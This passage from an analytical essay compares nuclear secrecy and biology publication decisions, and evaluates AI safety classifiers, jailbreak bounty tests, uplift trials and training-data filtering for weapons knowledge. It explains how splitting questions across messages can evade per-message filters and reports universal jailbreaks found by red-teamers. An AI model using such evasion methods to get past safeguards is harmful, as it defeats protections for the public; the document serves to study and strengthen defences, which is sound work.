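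The official boundary between secret and public information hardly moved in response. In 2015 the Energy Department told Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, to cut about 10% of his history of the bomb. Wellerstein, who had helped Ford with his sources, saw nothing in the book that wasn't already available elsewhere, some of it in a well-known history published twenty years earlier. But the reviewers had to follow a guide that allowed only a few bare statements about the weapon, without elaboration. Ford refused to make the cuts and published the book, which was sold on Amazon. A filter trained on the reviewers' decisions would flag about a tenth of its text, even though it is already public.

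### Harmless parts, sensitive whole

The government's argument about Morland's article describes a general difficulty for filters, the combination problem, which the comparison of commercial and submarine reactor fuel also raised: facts that are harmless apart can be sensitive together. Written out for a filter, let *h*(*S*) be how much a set of statements *S* would help a weapon-maker, and let *t* be the level above which the filter blocks. A filter that judges one message at a time checks that

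*h*({*x*₁}) < *t*, *h*({*x*₂}) < *t*, and so on up to *h*({*x*ₙ}) < *t*.

The filter never calculates *h*({*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ}), the score for all the answers together, which can be far above the threshold *t*. Suppose it blocks anything that scores over 50 out of 100, and someone asks eight questions whose answers score 10 each. All eight answers pass, even if an expert who read them together would score them at 90.

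AI models make the problem more pressing because pulling scattered sources together is one of their strengths. Morland needed months of interviews, and Warren thought Morland's skill at sorting relevant from irrelevant facts was part of what made the article dangerous. A model can supply much of that skill to someone who lacks it. Zhang and Henderson worry in particular that systems that carry out research on their own could reconstruct secrets using tools such as web search, but they did not test this. The Livermore result is not a substitute for such a test, because those physicists spent years on calculations as well as reading.

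The combination problem is worse for a filter when the user does the combining. If the user collects separate answers and assembles them at home, the dangerous whole never appears on the company's computers. A user who asks the model to assemble them gets the result in a single answer, which an output filter can judge as it would have judged Morland's article. As models get better at synthesis, more users will presumably ask for the finished product, which gives the filter a better chance than it would have against a patient collector.

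Training-data filters are in a weaker position because they normally judge one document at a time, before the model exists, and the model later combines information across documents. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove public documents that are harmless in isolation, and would need something like Livermore's missing bibliography to know which ones to remove.

A conversation filter can score the whole conversation, or everything one account has asked over a month. But people with good reasons also ask many related questions. A historian writing a chapter on the hydrogen bomb may well research the same topics as Morland, so a filter that scores a month of questions together will probably flag more historians. It will also miss anyone who spreads their questions over several services.

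### What secrecy still protects

Nuclear secrecy is still useful, partly because public accounts may be wrong. Warren rejected the newspaper articles because they contained many ideas with no indication of which mattered. A country that relied on them could waste years. A model trained on the same articles learns the wrong guesses along with the right ones and has no secret document to check them against. It may be able to rule out some guesses by calculation, as the Livermore team presumably did, so this protection probably weakens as models get better at physics.

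Official silence leaves readers unsure whether public claims about nuclear weapons are true. Soon after the war, American officials adopted a policy of "no comment" on what outsiders wrote about the bomb. Wellerstein gives an example from 1950, when *Scientific American* ran two articles on the hydrogen bomb. Louis Ridenour, who had no connection with weapons work, wrote the first without interference. Bethe wrote the second, and officials made him delete a basic statement that had already appeared in Ridenour's article. Readers could treat the statement as Ridenour's opinion, but coming from Bethe it would have hinted at what the government's scientists had found.

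On this reasoning, a model's answer reveals less than an official's, because the model was presumably never trained on the secret files. But a filter built with official help could reveal more through its refusals. If it answered nine speculative questions about weapons and refused the tenth, a careful observer might take the refusal as confirmation, much as readers took the government's lawsuit as proof that Morland was right. Officials once made this mistake when they commented on one paragraph of a manuscript but declined to comment on another. A developer can avoid it by refusing many questions that don't touch on secrets, but students and historians would then get fewer answers.

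A correct design is also not enough to build a weapon. Frank said at the Livermore briefings that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on understanding was much harder. Building a bomb takes practical skills that people mostly learn by working alongside others who have them. It also takes plutonium or enriched uranium, whose scarcity is a barrier no matter what information a model provides. Selden was less reassuring when he thought back on the experiment after the attacks of September 2001. He thought a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could do it.

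Secrecy seems to have helped AI developers mainly by keeping reliable text scarce, because much of what the public can read about nuclear weapon design is guesswork that no official has confirmed.

### Publication decisions in biology

In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned the court that genetic engineering might one day produce a discovery too dangerous to publish. Some secret biology has leaked. Aftergood recalls that in 2002 the government turned out to be selling declassified papers on producing biological weapons, and then withdrew thousands of documents. But most of the results that worry biosecurity specialists come from open laboratories, where the important decision is whether to publish.

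In October 2005 the journal *Science* published a paper by Terrence Tumpey and colleagues, who had rebuilt the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. *Nature* published the last parts of its genetic sequence the same week. Shortly before publication, health officials had asked the NSABB, the board that later split over bird flu, to look at the work. The board voted unanimously for publication, reasoning that understanding the virus would help doctors prepare for the next pandemic. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, objected to the late intervention. He wrote that officials could not stop a paper by calling it sensitive, and that under NSDD-189 they would have had to classify it.

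The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy attacked the decision in The New York Times. They argued that the sequence was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb because making a virus doesn't require plutonium. Their comparison understated the skill involved, since few laboratories could have repeated the work in 2005, but they were right that the physical barriers to making a virus and a bomb differ. The government responded by adding the rebuilt virus to the select agent list, which does not restrict the published sequence.

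Two journals rejected the 2018 horsepox paper before *PLOS ONE* published it. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had built horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature, from DNA they ordered from a company for about $100,000. They hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the work would show others how to recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. *PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research reviewed the paper and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks and that the methods were already known.

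This dispute repeated the one over the *Progressive* article. The journal's committee argued, as Morland's editors had, that the parts were already public, while critics took the government's earlier position that nobody had yet put them together, in this case for a virus of this kind, and shown that it worked. This time no statute applied and there was no judge to decide, so an author refused by two journals could go to a third.

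Both virus papers are also harder to filter than the nuclear literature because readers have more reason to trust them. Experts reviewed them, their authors signed them, the experiments had worked, and officials have not left readers in doubt by staying silent. As training material, both papers are much closer to Bethe's article than to Ridenour's.

Withholding the horsepox paper in 2018 would have kept less secret than it seemed, because Evans had described the result to a World Health Organization committee in 2016 and newspapers had reported it in 2017. By then it was public knowledge that the virus could be synthesized. The Livermore physicists listed knowing that an atomic bomb could be built as one of their advantages over the scientists who built the first one.

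## Tests of filters on conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that its nuclear filter had caught nearly 95% of the harmful questions in a test and flagged none of the harmless ones. The company had built the filter from the NNSA's risk indicators, so the result gives some indication of how well a conversation filter based on official nuclear advice can work. Developers have also published results for chemical and biological filters, which they built without an official list of secrets. Some of those results look about as good, but the tests differ too much to show which field is easier to filter.

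### The nuclear filter and its test

The NNSA's indicators are meant to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. To test the filter it built from them, Anthropic took example questions from the agency and generated many more, some harmful and some harmless, for a total of more than 300, according to FedScoop. Anthropic ran them through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. The company then adjusted the filter, and the two repeated the process. The filter's published detection rate is 94.8%, with no false positives, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

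Anthropic did not say how many of the questions were harmless, but these figures are enough to estimate it. Let *h* be the share of test questions that were harmful. The filter got 94.8% of those right and all of the others, so

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962,

which gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. (Because Anthropic rounded its percentages, the true share could be anywhere from 71% to 75%.) In a set of 300 questions, about 220 would be harmful and 80 harmless, and the filter would have missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

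The filter flagged none of the 80 harmless questions, but 80 are too few to show that false positives are rare. A filter that wrongly flags about 3.7% of harmless questions, or one in 27, would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). By similar reasoning, the true detection rate could be from about 91% to 97%.

Those ranges account only for chance in a small sample. They also assume that the filter had not learned from the test questions, which is doubtful. Anthropic and the NNSA tested and adjusted the filter over several rounds, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says the company used the invented questions both to train the filter and to test it. If the final score came from questions that had already guided the adjustments, the filter would probably do worse on new ones.

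The test could not reveal mistakes in the indicators either, because the NNSA also supplied the example questions and checked the labels. If the agency had overlooked a kind of dangerous question, the test set would probably have lacked it too.

### When almost every conversation is harmless

Nearly three-quarters of the test questions were harmful. The share is presumably tiny among real conversations about nuclear subjects, because most people ask about power stations, homework or the news. Precision would therefore be lower in real use than in the test.

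Suppose again that ten conversations in a million are harmful, and that a filter with Anthropic's published detection rate screens a million nuclear conversations. It would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the most that fits the test) | 37,000 | 0.03% |
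| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many real nuclear conversations are harmful, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows that the perfect score on 80 harmless questions is weak evidence of high precision in ordinary use. Anthropic would have needed a perfect score on about 300,000 harmless questions to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.001%.

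Rechecking flagged conversations with a second filter reduces false alarms. Suppose the second filter has the same detection rate as the first and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first filter's. The 10,000 false alarms in the table would fall to 100, and the combined detection rate would fall from 95% to 90%. However, filters trained on the same labels will often misclassify the same ambiguous questions, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

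The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the developer responds to it. If a filter blocks answers, 10,000 false alarms would mean 10,000 refusals to students, engineers and journalists. Anthropic's nuclear filter monitors conversations. It has raised false alarms in live use, but a flag can lead to a closer look instead of a refusal.

A biology filter has the same arithmetic problem if harmful biology conversations are equally rare. A clear official line would help only if it lowered the false-positive rate, and the nuclear test was too small to show whether it did.

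### Chemical and biological filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds conversation filters from a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The chemical weapons version lists buying or purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. A language model writes example questions and answers of each kind, and the filter learns from them.

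The risk indicators serve much the same purpose for the nuclear filter as the constitution does for these filters. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to describe harmless content too, because otherwise the filters refuse too much. The public nuclear rules would help with this, since they list the subjects that officials presume to be open.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They offered prizes of up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets the model to answer nearly all dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying. None got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a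 product.

A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, caused far fewer needless refusals. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data. With the filter, the system blocked about 95% of attempts, compared with 14% when the model had only its own safety training. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, as one would expect, because those are the harmless questions most like the harmful ones. The filter increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

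When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the broader list covering all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The two refusal figures do not measure exactly the same thing, but the gap between them suggests that the number of false alarms depends a good deal on how much the written description covers, even when the filter's design stays the same.

Anthropic began using filters of this type in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they at first covered only biological weapons. The company sorted uses into those it prohibits, those that relate to the threat but could be legitimate, and those that are clearly fine. It consulted biosecurity specialists about how someone might use a model to make a weapon. It also set up a way for vetted organisations to get exemptions,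 since some legitimate scientists need answers that the filter would block.

Anthropic had no born-secret doctrine or government classification guide to copy for biology, yet it was running a biology filter three months before it announced the nuclear one. This is good evidence that a developer, with expert help, can draw a usable line between the biology content to block and the content to allow. It is weaker evidence that the line is in the right place, because Anthropic chose both the categories and the tests.

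### Cheaper filters and harder questions

The amount of computation a filter uses matters because a developer may screen every conversation, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor to Anthropic's first filters. The first stage is a check that uses very little computation and examines the model's internal activity while the model writes an answer. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter that uses more computation, and the system combines their scores. Combining them works well because the mistakes of these two kinds of filter overlap less than those of two ordinary filters. The first-stage check was also more likely than an ordinary filter to flag harmless scientific questions, so it would be a poor filter by itself.

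The new system judges each answer together with the question that led to it. The first version judged them separately, which left it open to attacks that made each look harmless on its own. Judging them together partly addresses the problem of harmless parts that combine into something sensitive, at least when all the parts are in one conversation.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to see what it would refuse. It flagged 0.05% of queries. In their side-by-side comparison, the earlier type of filter refused 0.073%, and two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, which makes the improvement look much larger, at more than sevenfold. The reduction in computing is more impressive, since the final system needs only 3.5% of the extra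 computing that the earlier type did.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. However, expert testers outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results only for biology. ChatGPT agent is a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI checks its conversations in two stages. A fast filter flags text about biology, and a slower model then sorts the flagged text into OpenAI's written categories: help with weaponisation, high-risk dual-use biology, and general explanation that would not let anyone carry out an experiment.

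In a test meant to resemble ordinary traffic, the fast filter detected 96% of biology conversations with a precision of 73.7%. A mistake at this stage mostly wastes computing time, because the slower model checks the conversation again. The slower model, whose task is closer to the nuclear filter's, detected 83.8% of the dangerous material in its test with a precision of 64.7%, so about 35 of every 100 items it flagged were acceptable.

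These figures look worse than the nuclear ones, but OpenAI deliberately chose hard test items. Some were jailbreaks that an earlier version of the same monitor had missed, and others were borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Specialists labelled each item by hand and checked their labels against one another. OpenAI does not give the share of items that were dangerous, so nobody else can calculate the false-positive rate. If half were dangerous, the rate would be about 46%. It would presumably be far lower on everyday biology questions, few of which are so borderline.

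OpenAI also admits that its line may not match expert opinion, because experts don't fully agree on dual-use research. It therefore sets the line cautiously and expects to refuse some harmless questions. Reviewers disagreed in the same way over the bird flu papers and the student projects. The figures don't separate the monitor's errors caused by unclear rules from those caused by deliberately difficult examples.

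### Why the scores cannot be ranked

| Filter | What the test used | Detection | False alarms | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's nuclear filter | Invented questions, about 73% harmful | 94.8% | None in about 80 harmless questions | Not stated |
| Sharma and colleagues' chemical filter | New kinds of jailbreak attempt | About 95% blocked | 0.38 points more refusals in ordinary traffic | 23.7% |
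| Cunningham and colleagues' final system | Attacks by paid testers, all four kinds of weapon | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of ordinary traffic | 3.5% of what the earlier type added |
| OpenAI's slower biology monitor | Past failures and borderline cases | 83.8% | 35% of flagged items | Not stated |

The nuclear and chemical figures are both about 95%, but they are not directly comparable. The chemical figure is for people actively trying to trick the system, and Anthropic does not describe the nuclear questions as attempts to do that. A filter that catches 95% of plainly worded questions could catch far fewer disguised ones. The chemical figure also includes refusals by the model itself, whereas the nuclear figure measures only the filter.

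The false-alarm figures measure different things. The nuclear test used harmless questions about nuclear subjects, while Cunningham and colleagues counted flags among all queries, including those about recipes and computer code. Suppose 1% of queries are about the sciences near these weapons, and all the flags are on those queries. Then flagging 0.05% of all queries would mean flagging 5% of the scientific ones, which is worse than the 3.7% upper limit for the nuclear filter. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that flagging a tiny share of all queries can still be a nuisance to one group of users.

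The developers also chose different thresholds. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous text, while Sharma and colleagues first capped false alarms and then sought the best detection rate within that limit. Either could have published different figures for the same filter by moving its threshold, so the scores reflect company policy as well as the difficulty of the subject.

A fair comparison would use one type of filter, with nuclear and biological test questions equally well disguised and labelled by equally qualified people. The tester would set the threshold so that the filter flagged, say, one harmless question in a thousand in each field, and then compare detection rates. Anthropic's tests on all four kinds of weapon come closest, because they used the same filter and testers throughout. In the 2025 contest, the easiest of the ten questions was answered in over 30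 reports and the hardest in four, so the subject of a question may matter a lot. But the headline results pool the fields, so they don't show whether answers to nuclear questions were harder to extract.

The nuclear and biological filters also need to stop somewhat different things. Anthropic's specialists judged that a model would contribute to making a weapon mostly through long projects with many exchanges. A filter that misses one question in twenty may still ruin such a project if its misses are scattered, because the person needs many answers. It fails badly if one trick gets past it every time, so the chemical and biological tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks. The published nuclear test scored questions one by one, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work over a whole project.

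### Who can check the nuclear filter

Outsiders cannot read the nuclear filter's criteria, so they have to trust them. They can't check, for example, whether an old bomb depot counts as a warning sign or whether the indicators cover threats to civilian nuclear sites.

Anthropic says others can use what it learned, and it has offered its resources to other leading AI developers. It also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. A second company could build its own filter and look for questions on which the two disagree. This would be a useful check on Anthropic's engineering but a less useful one on the indicators, because anything missing from the indicators would be missing from both filters. Sharing with a few companies also doesn't help a historian who wants to know why a question was a problem.

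Outsiders could check the false-positive rate without seeing any secrets. Historians, doctors and reactor engineers could write several thousand ordinary questions from their own work, and Anthropic could report how many the filter flagged. No flags in 3,000 questions would put the rate below about 0.1%. Anthropic would have to cooperate, because users can't tell when a filter that only monitors conversations has flagged them.

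Secrecy hinders tests of whether a filter misses dangerous questions much more than tests of whether it refuses harmless ones. To measure the detection rate, a tester needs realistic dangerous questions and someone who knows whether they are dangerous, but the people who know most about weapon design are bound by secrecy rules.

Relying on one agency is also risky. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use it. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists the Energy Department among the users, with Claude available across the Livermore weapons laboratory. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the department, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's products. If such a dispute ends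 the cooperation, the company keeps its filter but loses the people who can tell it whether the labels are still right, whereas a company that loses a biosecurity adviser can hire another.

OpenAI has had less help with nuclear testing to lose. Its o1 testers worked without Restricted Data. The ChatGPT agent system card, from July 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It gives detection rates for biology filters but has no nuclear assessment for comparison.

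### Outside tests in biology

Several outside groups tested ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards before its release. Sixteen people with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. They reported 25 cases in which the system seemed to refuse harmless questions. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the system for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses.

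The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the most access. OpenAI showed the institute the unpublished text of its policy and the reasoning its monitors produced when judging a conversation. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI says it fixed them all. Access to the policy text lets a tester tell whether a filter misapplied its rule or the rule omitted something dangerous. Readers of Anthropic's published nuclear results cannot make that distinction.

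However, biology testing is only partly open. OpenAI kept its full safeguards report private because the details could help attackers. A university virologist can read the broad categories but can't rerun the tests. Still, unlike in nuclear testing, OpenAI could choose among many qualified outsiders and show them the rules without waiting for a government to decide what they were allowed to know.

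Scientists can also test whether a model helps people at all. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

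Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction. The group with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, their estimated chance of success was about 1.4 times that of the internet-only group, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people modestly or helped them considerably. The models dated from mid-2025, and better ones might help more.

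Hong and colleagues used models with the companies' conversation filters switched off, so the trial did not test a filter. The results are still relevant to what a filter can achieve, because a filter can prevent harm only by blocking help that the model would otherwise give, and the models in this trial gave little help with finishing the work.

OpenAI ran a smaller test with its safeguards on. People without a background in biology took two one-hour written quizzes on biological threats, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. The average score on one subject was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the test to detect a large effect and found none, but the test could have missed a smaller one.

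Hong and colleagues had no group using a filtered model, and OpenAI's quizzes had no group using an unfiltered one, so neither test can show how much difference filtering makes. A trial could measure this difference directly by comparing three groups, one using the internet alone, one using an unfiltered model and one using a filtered model.

Biologists could run such a trial with harmless stand-in tasks and publish the results. A nuclear version would be much harder to publish. If it asked participants to design a weapon, they would need clearances, and officials would probably withhold much of the report, as with the Livermore experiment. Researchers could use general physics problems instead, but they would need someone with access to the secrets to judge how closely those problems resemble the real work.

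## Experiments on leaving data out of training

A conversation filter has fewer answers to block if the model never learned the dangerous material, and this is the best reason to expect nuclear weapons to be an easier subject than biology. The weapons laboratories keep their secret documents off the internet, so a company that trains a model on web pages never collects them, and nobody there has to recognise a secret to keep it out. A developer who wants the same result in biology has to find the worrying papers among millions of harmless ones and remove them.

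### What commercial models lack

In 2025, the weapons laboratories Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built a joint AI model as a pilot project. The project's leader, Siva Rajamanickam, said that commercial models "often fall short in their response to NNSA mission-relevant queries" (Sandia Lab News, *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, 2025). He attributed this to their lack of access to the laboratories' specialised data. Carlson (2026) gives the same explanation in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*.

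Each laboratory trains a copy of the same openly available model on its own documents and shares only the updated parameters, which the project averages and sends back for the next round. The researchers first tried this on public research papers. Sandia's initial set of real laboratory data came to about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method now runs on classified machines and that the laboratories have used it to train models on their own data.

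Rajamanickam's remark suggests that secrecy leaves a gap in what commercial models learn, but it doesn't show how dangerous those models are. The project has not published scores comparing commercial models with its own on the same questions. "Mission-relevant" questions could concern anything the laboratories do, including their software and equipment, and presumably few resemble a terrorist's question. A model's answers can disappoint an experienced weapon designer and still contain much that a novice doesn't know. Rajamanickam was also explaining why his project was worth doing.

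Secrecy no longer keeps sensitive text out of the training data for the laboratories' own model, so they have to protect the model itself. Sandia Lab News reports that research will continue into preventing the model from memorising or reproducing the shared data. Kotevska and colleagues treat even the exchange of parameters between laboratories as a remaining risk that needs controls. Zhang and Henderson's question of whether a model's parameters can hold nuclear secrets is therefore a practical one for the government too.

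### Whether the nuclear filter has anything to catch

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater", according to a summary from the institute. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The same reasoning applies to the NNSA's year of probing Claude, because a model that never learned any secrets looks just as safe to a tester as one with an excellent filter.

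When Anthropic announced the filter, it said that as models become more capable, it needs to monitor whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. This was not a reply to Khlaaf, but it answers part of her objection, since a later model might infer things that were missing from its training data. Preparing for that is sensible, but tests on today's models can't measure how well the filter would handle knowledge that only a future model will have.

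The objection also leaves out that a conversation filter can label questions as well as answers. Someone who asks Claude for a bomb design reveals something about their intentions even if Claude can't provide one, and Anthropic can look more closely at the account. Khlaaf's point is therefore a stronger argument against using the filter to withhold secrets than against using it to monitor users.

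Her objection supports the claim that nuclear weapons are the safer subject. If all the dangerous information is secret, which is the claim's second premise, then models trained on the open web lack it. But the objection weakens the main evidence for the third premise, that people can use the line between secret and public information to make useful labels. Anthropic's detection rate of 94.8% shows that the filter recognises worrying questions, but not that it has ever withheld an answer that would have helped someone build a weapon.

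The objection also depends on the second premise being true. If a group could design a crude device from public information, as Lackner and Kara suspect, then a model trained on the web may have learned something dangerous, and filtering would be useful. If secrecy rules cover the dangerous material, developers have little to filter; otherwise, the rules are a poor guide to what needs filtering.

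### Removing biology from web text

Virology papers are on the open web, so AI developers have had to test whether they can remove that knowledge from training data themselves. In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which was small by commercial standards.

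In the filter's first stage, an AI model listed key terms from 24,453 documents that stand in for dangerous biological literature. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small language model, which the researchers had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, judged the rest. This stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

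O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing every document the key terms caught, without the second stage. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. Adding the second stage in the final part reduced the share removed to 5.0%, clearing nearly half of the documents the key terms had caught. The Energy Department's key-word booklet also catches too many documents and relies on a similar second check, but an expert with a security clearance does the checking, whereas the biology experiment used a program trained on openly available examples.

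O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless themselves but test knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. On a version of the test that didn't show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

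The researchers then tested whether the effect would last, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can train them further. They trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted learning this material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either.

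Casper told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, writing that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount and that someone able to retrain a model briefly could probably afford to continue for longer. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP question sets and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous text would probably be even harder to put together.

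Secrecy might help the effects of filtering training data last longer for nuclear weapons than for biology, even if it does little to help a developer build the filter. To teach a filtered model how to design a nuclear weapon, someone would need reliable text on the subject, which officials keep scarce. A person retraining a biology model could start with published journals. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would not apply to nuclear information that is already public.

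Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for bad behaviour such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a model can produce abusive text without having learned precise facts. If they are right, developers should be able to filter out public nuclear weapons knowledge for the same reason they can filter out dangerous virology, whether or not the government also keeps secrets.

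O'Brien and colleagues tested only models that had no training in following instructions, using multiple-choice questions about stand-in knowledge. A low score suggests that a model would be less helpful to someone planning an attack, but the researchers did not test that with people.

Other researchers have tried to make the lost knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous text. They trained models on filtered data, pausing repeatedly to make the models worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also affected how well the models handled text they were meant to learn. A developer presumably needs samples of the unwanted text to do this, so a company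 could use the method for published virology but not for nuclear secrets it has never seen.

### A filter for four kinds of weapon

Anthropic has run an experiment that includes nuclear weapons, at least in name. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on the rest.

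Chen and colleagues first had to choose a way of recognising harmful documents. They had no labelled documents to test on, so they had AI models write harmful ones by answering dangerous questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The best filter, a large model following a written description of harmful content, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines detection rate and precision, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model that had learned from labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used the small one and tried adding the large one as a second check.

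The second check made the results worse. With it, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ from the invented ones. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in simple instructions, whereas a filter trained on labelled examples can pick up finer distinctions. Adding a list of dangerous names to the small model's judgement did not consistently improve the results either.

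This should lower confidence in the scores of Anthropic's nuclear conversation filter, which also come from invented material. It also weakens the idea that a developer only needs to use the government's written rules on what is secret. If filters learn better from examples than from descriptions, a large set of labelled documents would be more useful, but secrecy keeps developers from getting the most informative ones.

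With the small model alone, filtering reduced accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of 33%, because guessing would get 25% of the questions right:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Both descriptions are correct, but the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. Its score was less than nine percentage points above chance. Filtering did not make the model significantly worse at general knowledge, natural science, prose, computer code or mathematics, although the mathematics results were erratic at other filter settings. Chen and colleagues left the effect of later training to future work.

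The study gives a single score for all four kinds of weapon, with no separate nuclear result. Its dangerous questions came from WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and computer security but not nuclear weapons. The filter may have removed a good deal of nuclear text, but the test could not measure the effect.

It is hard to learn more from what companies do in practice. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies have the resources for such work but are "incredibly secretive" about it. OpenAI has said that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data for an open-weight model. It reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it apparently used the same tool for both biology and nuclear weapons.

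### Removing genetic sequences

Some biology models learn from protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary language. Bloomfield and colleagues summarise two cases in which developers left some viral data out of training. ESM3, which generates new proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when it was trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, which models genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It then did poorly at predicting how well viruses that infect people would fare.

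Black and colleagues (2025) later trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data that had been excluded, which restored some of the missing ability. This is good evidence that the missing data caused the weakness. It also shows that excluding data from an open-weight model offers limited protection while others can still get the data.

Sequences are usually easier to remove from training data than text. Sequence databases usually record which organism each entry came from, so a developer can remove a whole group of viruses by its label, without anyone reading and judging the entries. Text is harder to filter because a finding about a virus may appear in a journal article, a review, a textbook and a news report, in different words each time. If a filter removes the article, the model may still learn the finding from the review. The filter also has to distinguish a paper that explains a dangerous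 method from one that only mentions it.

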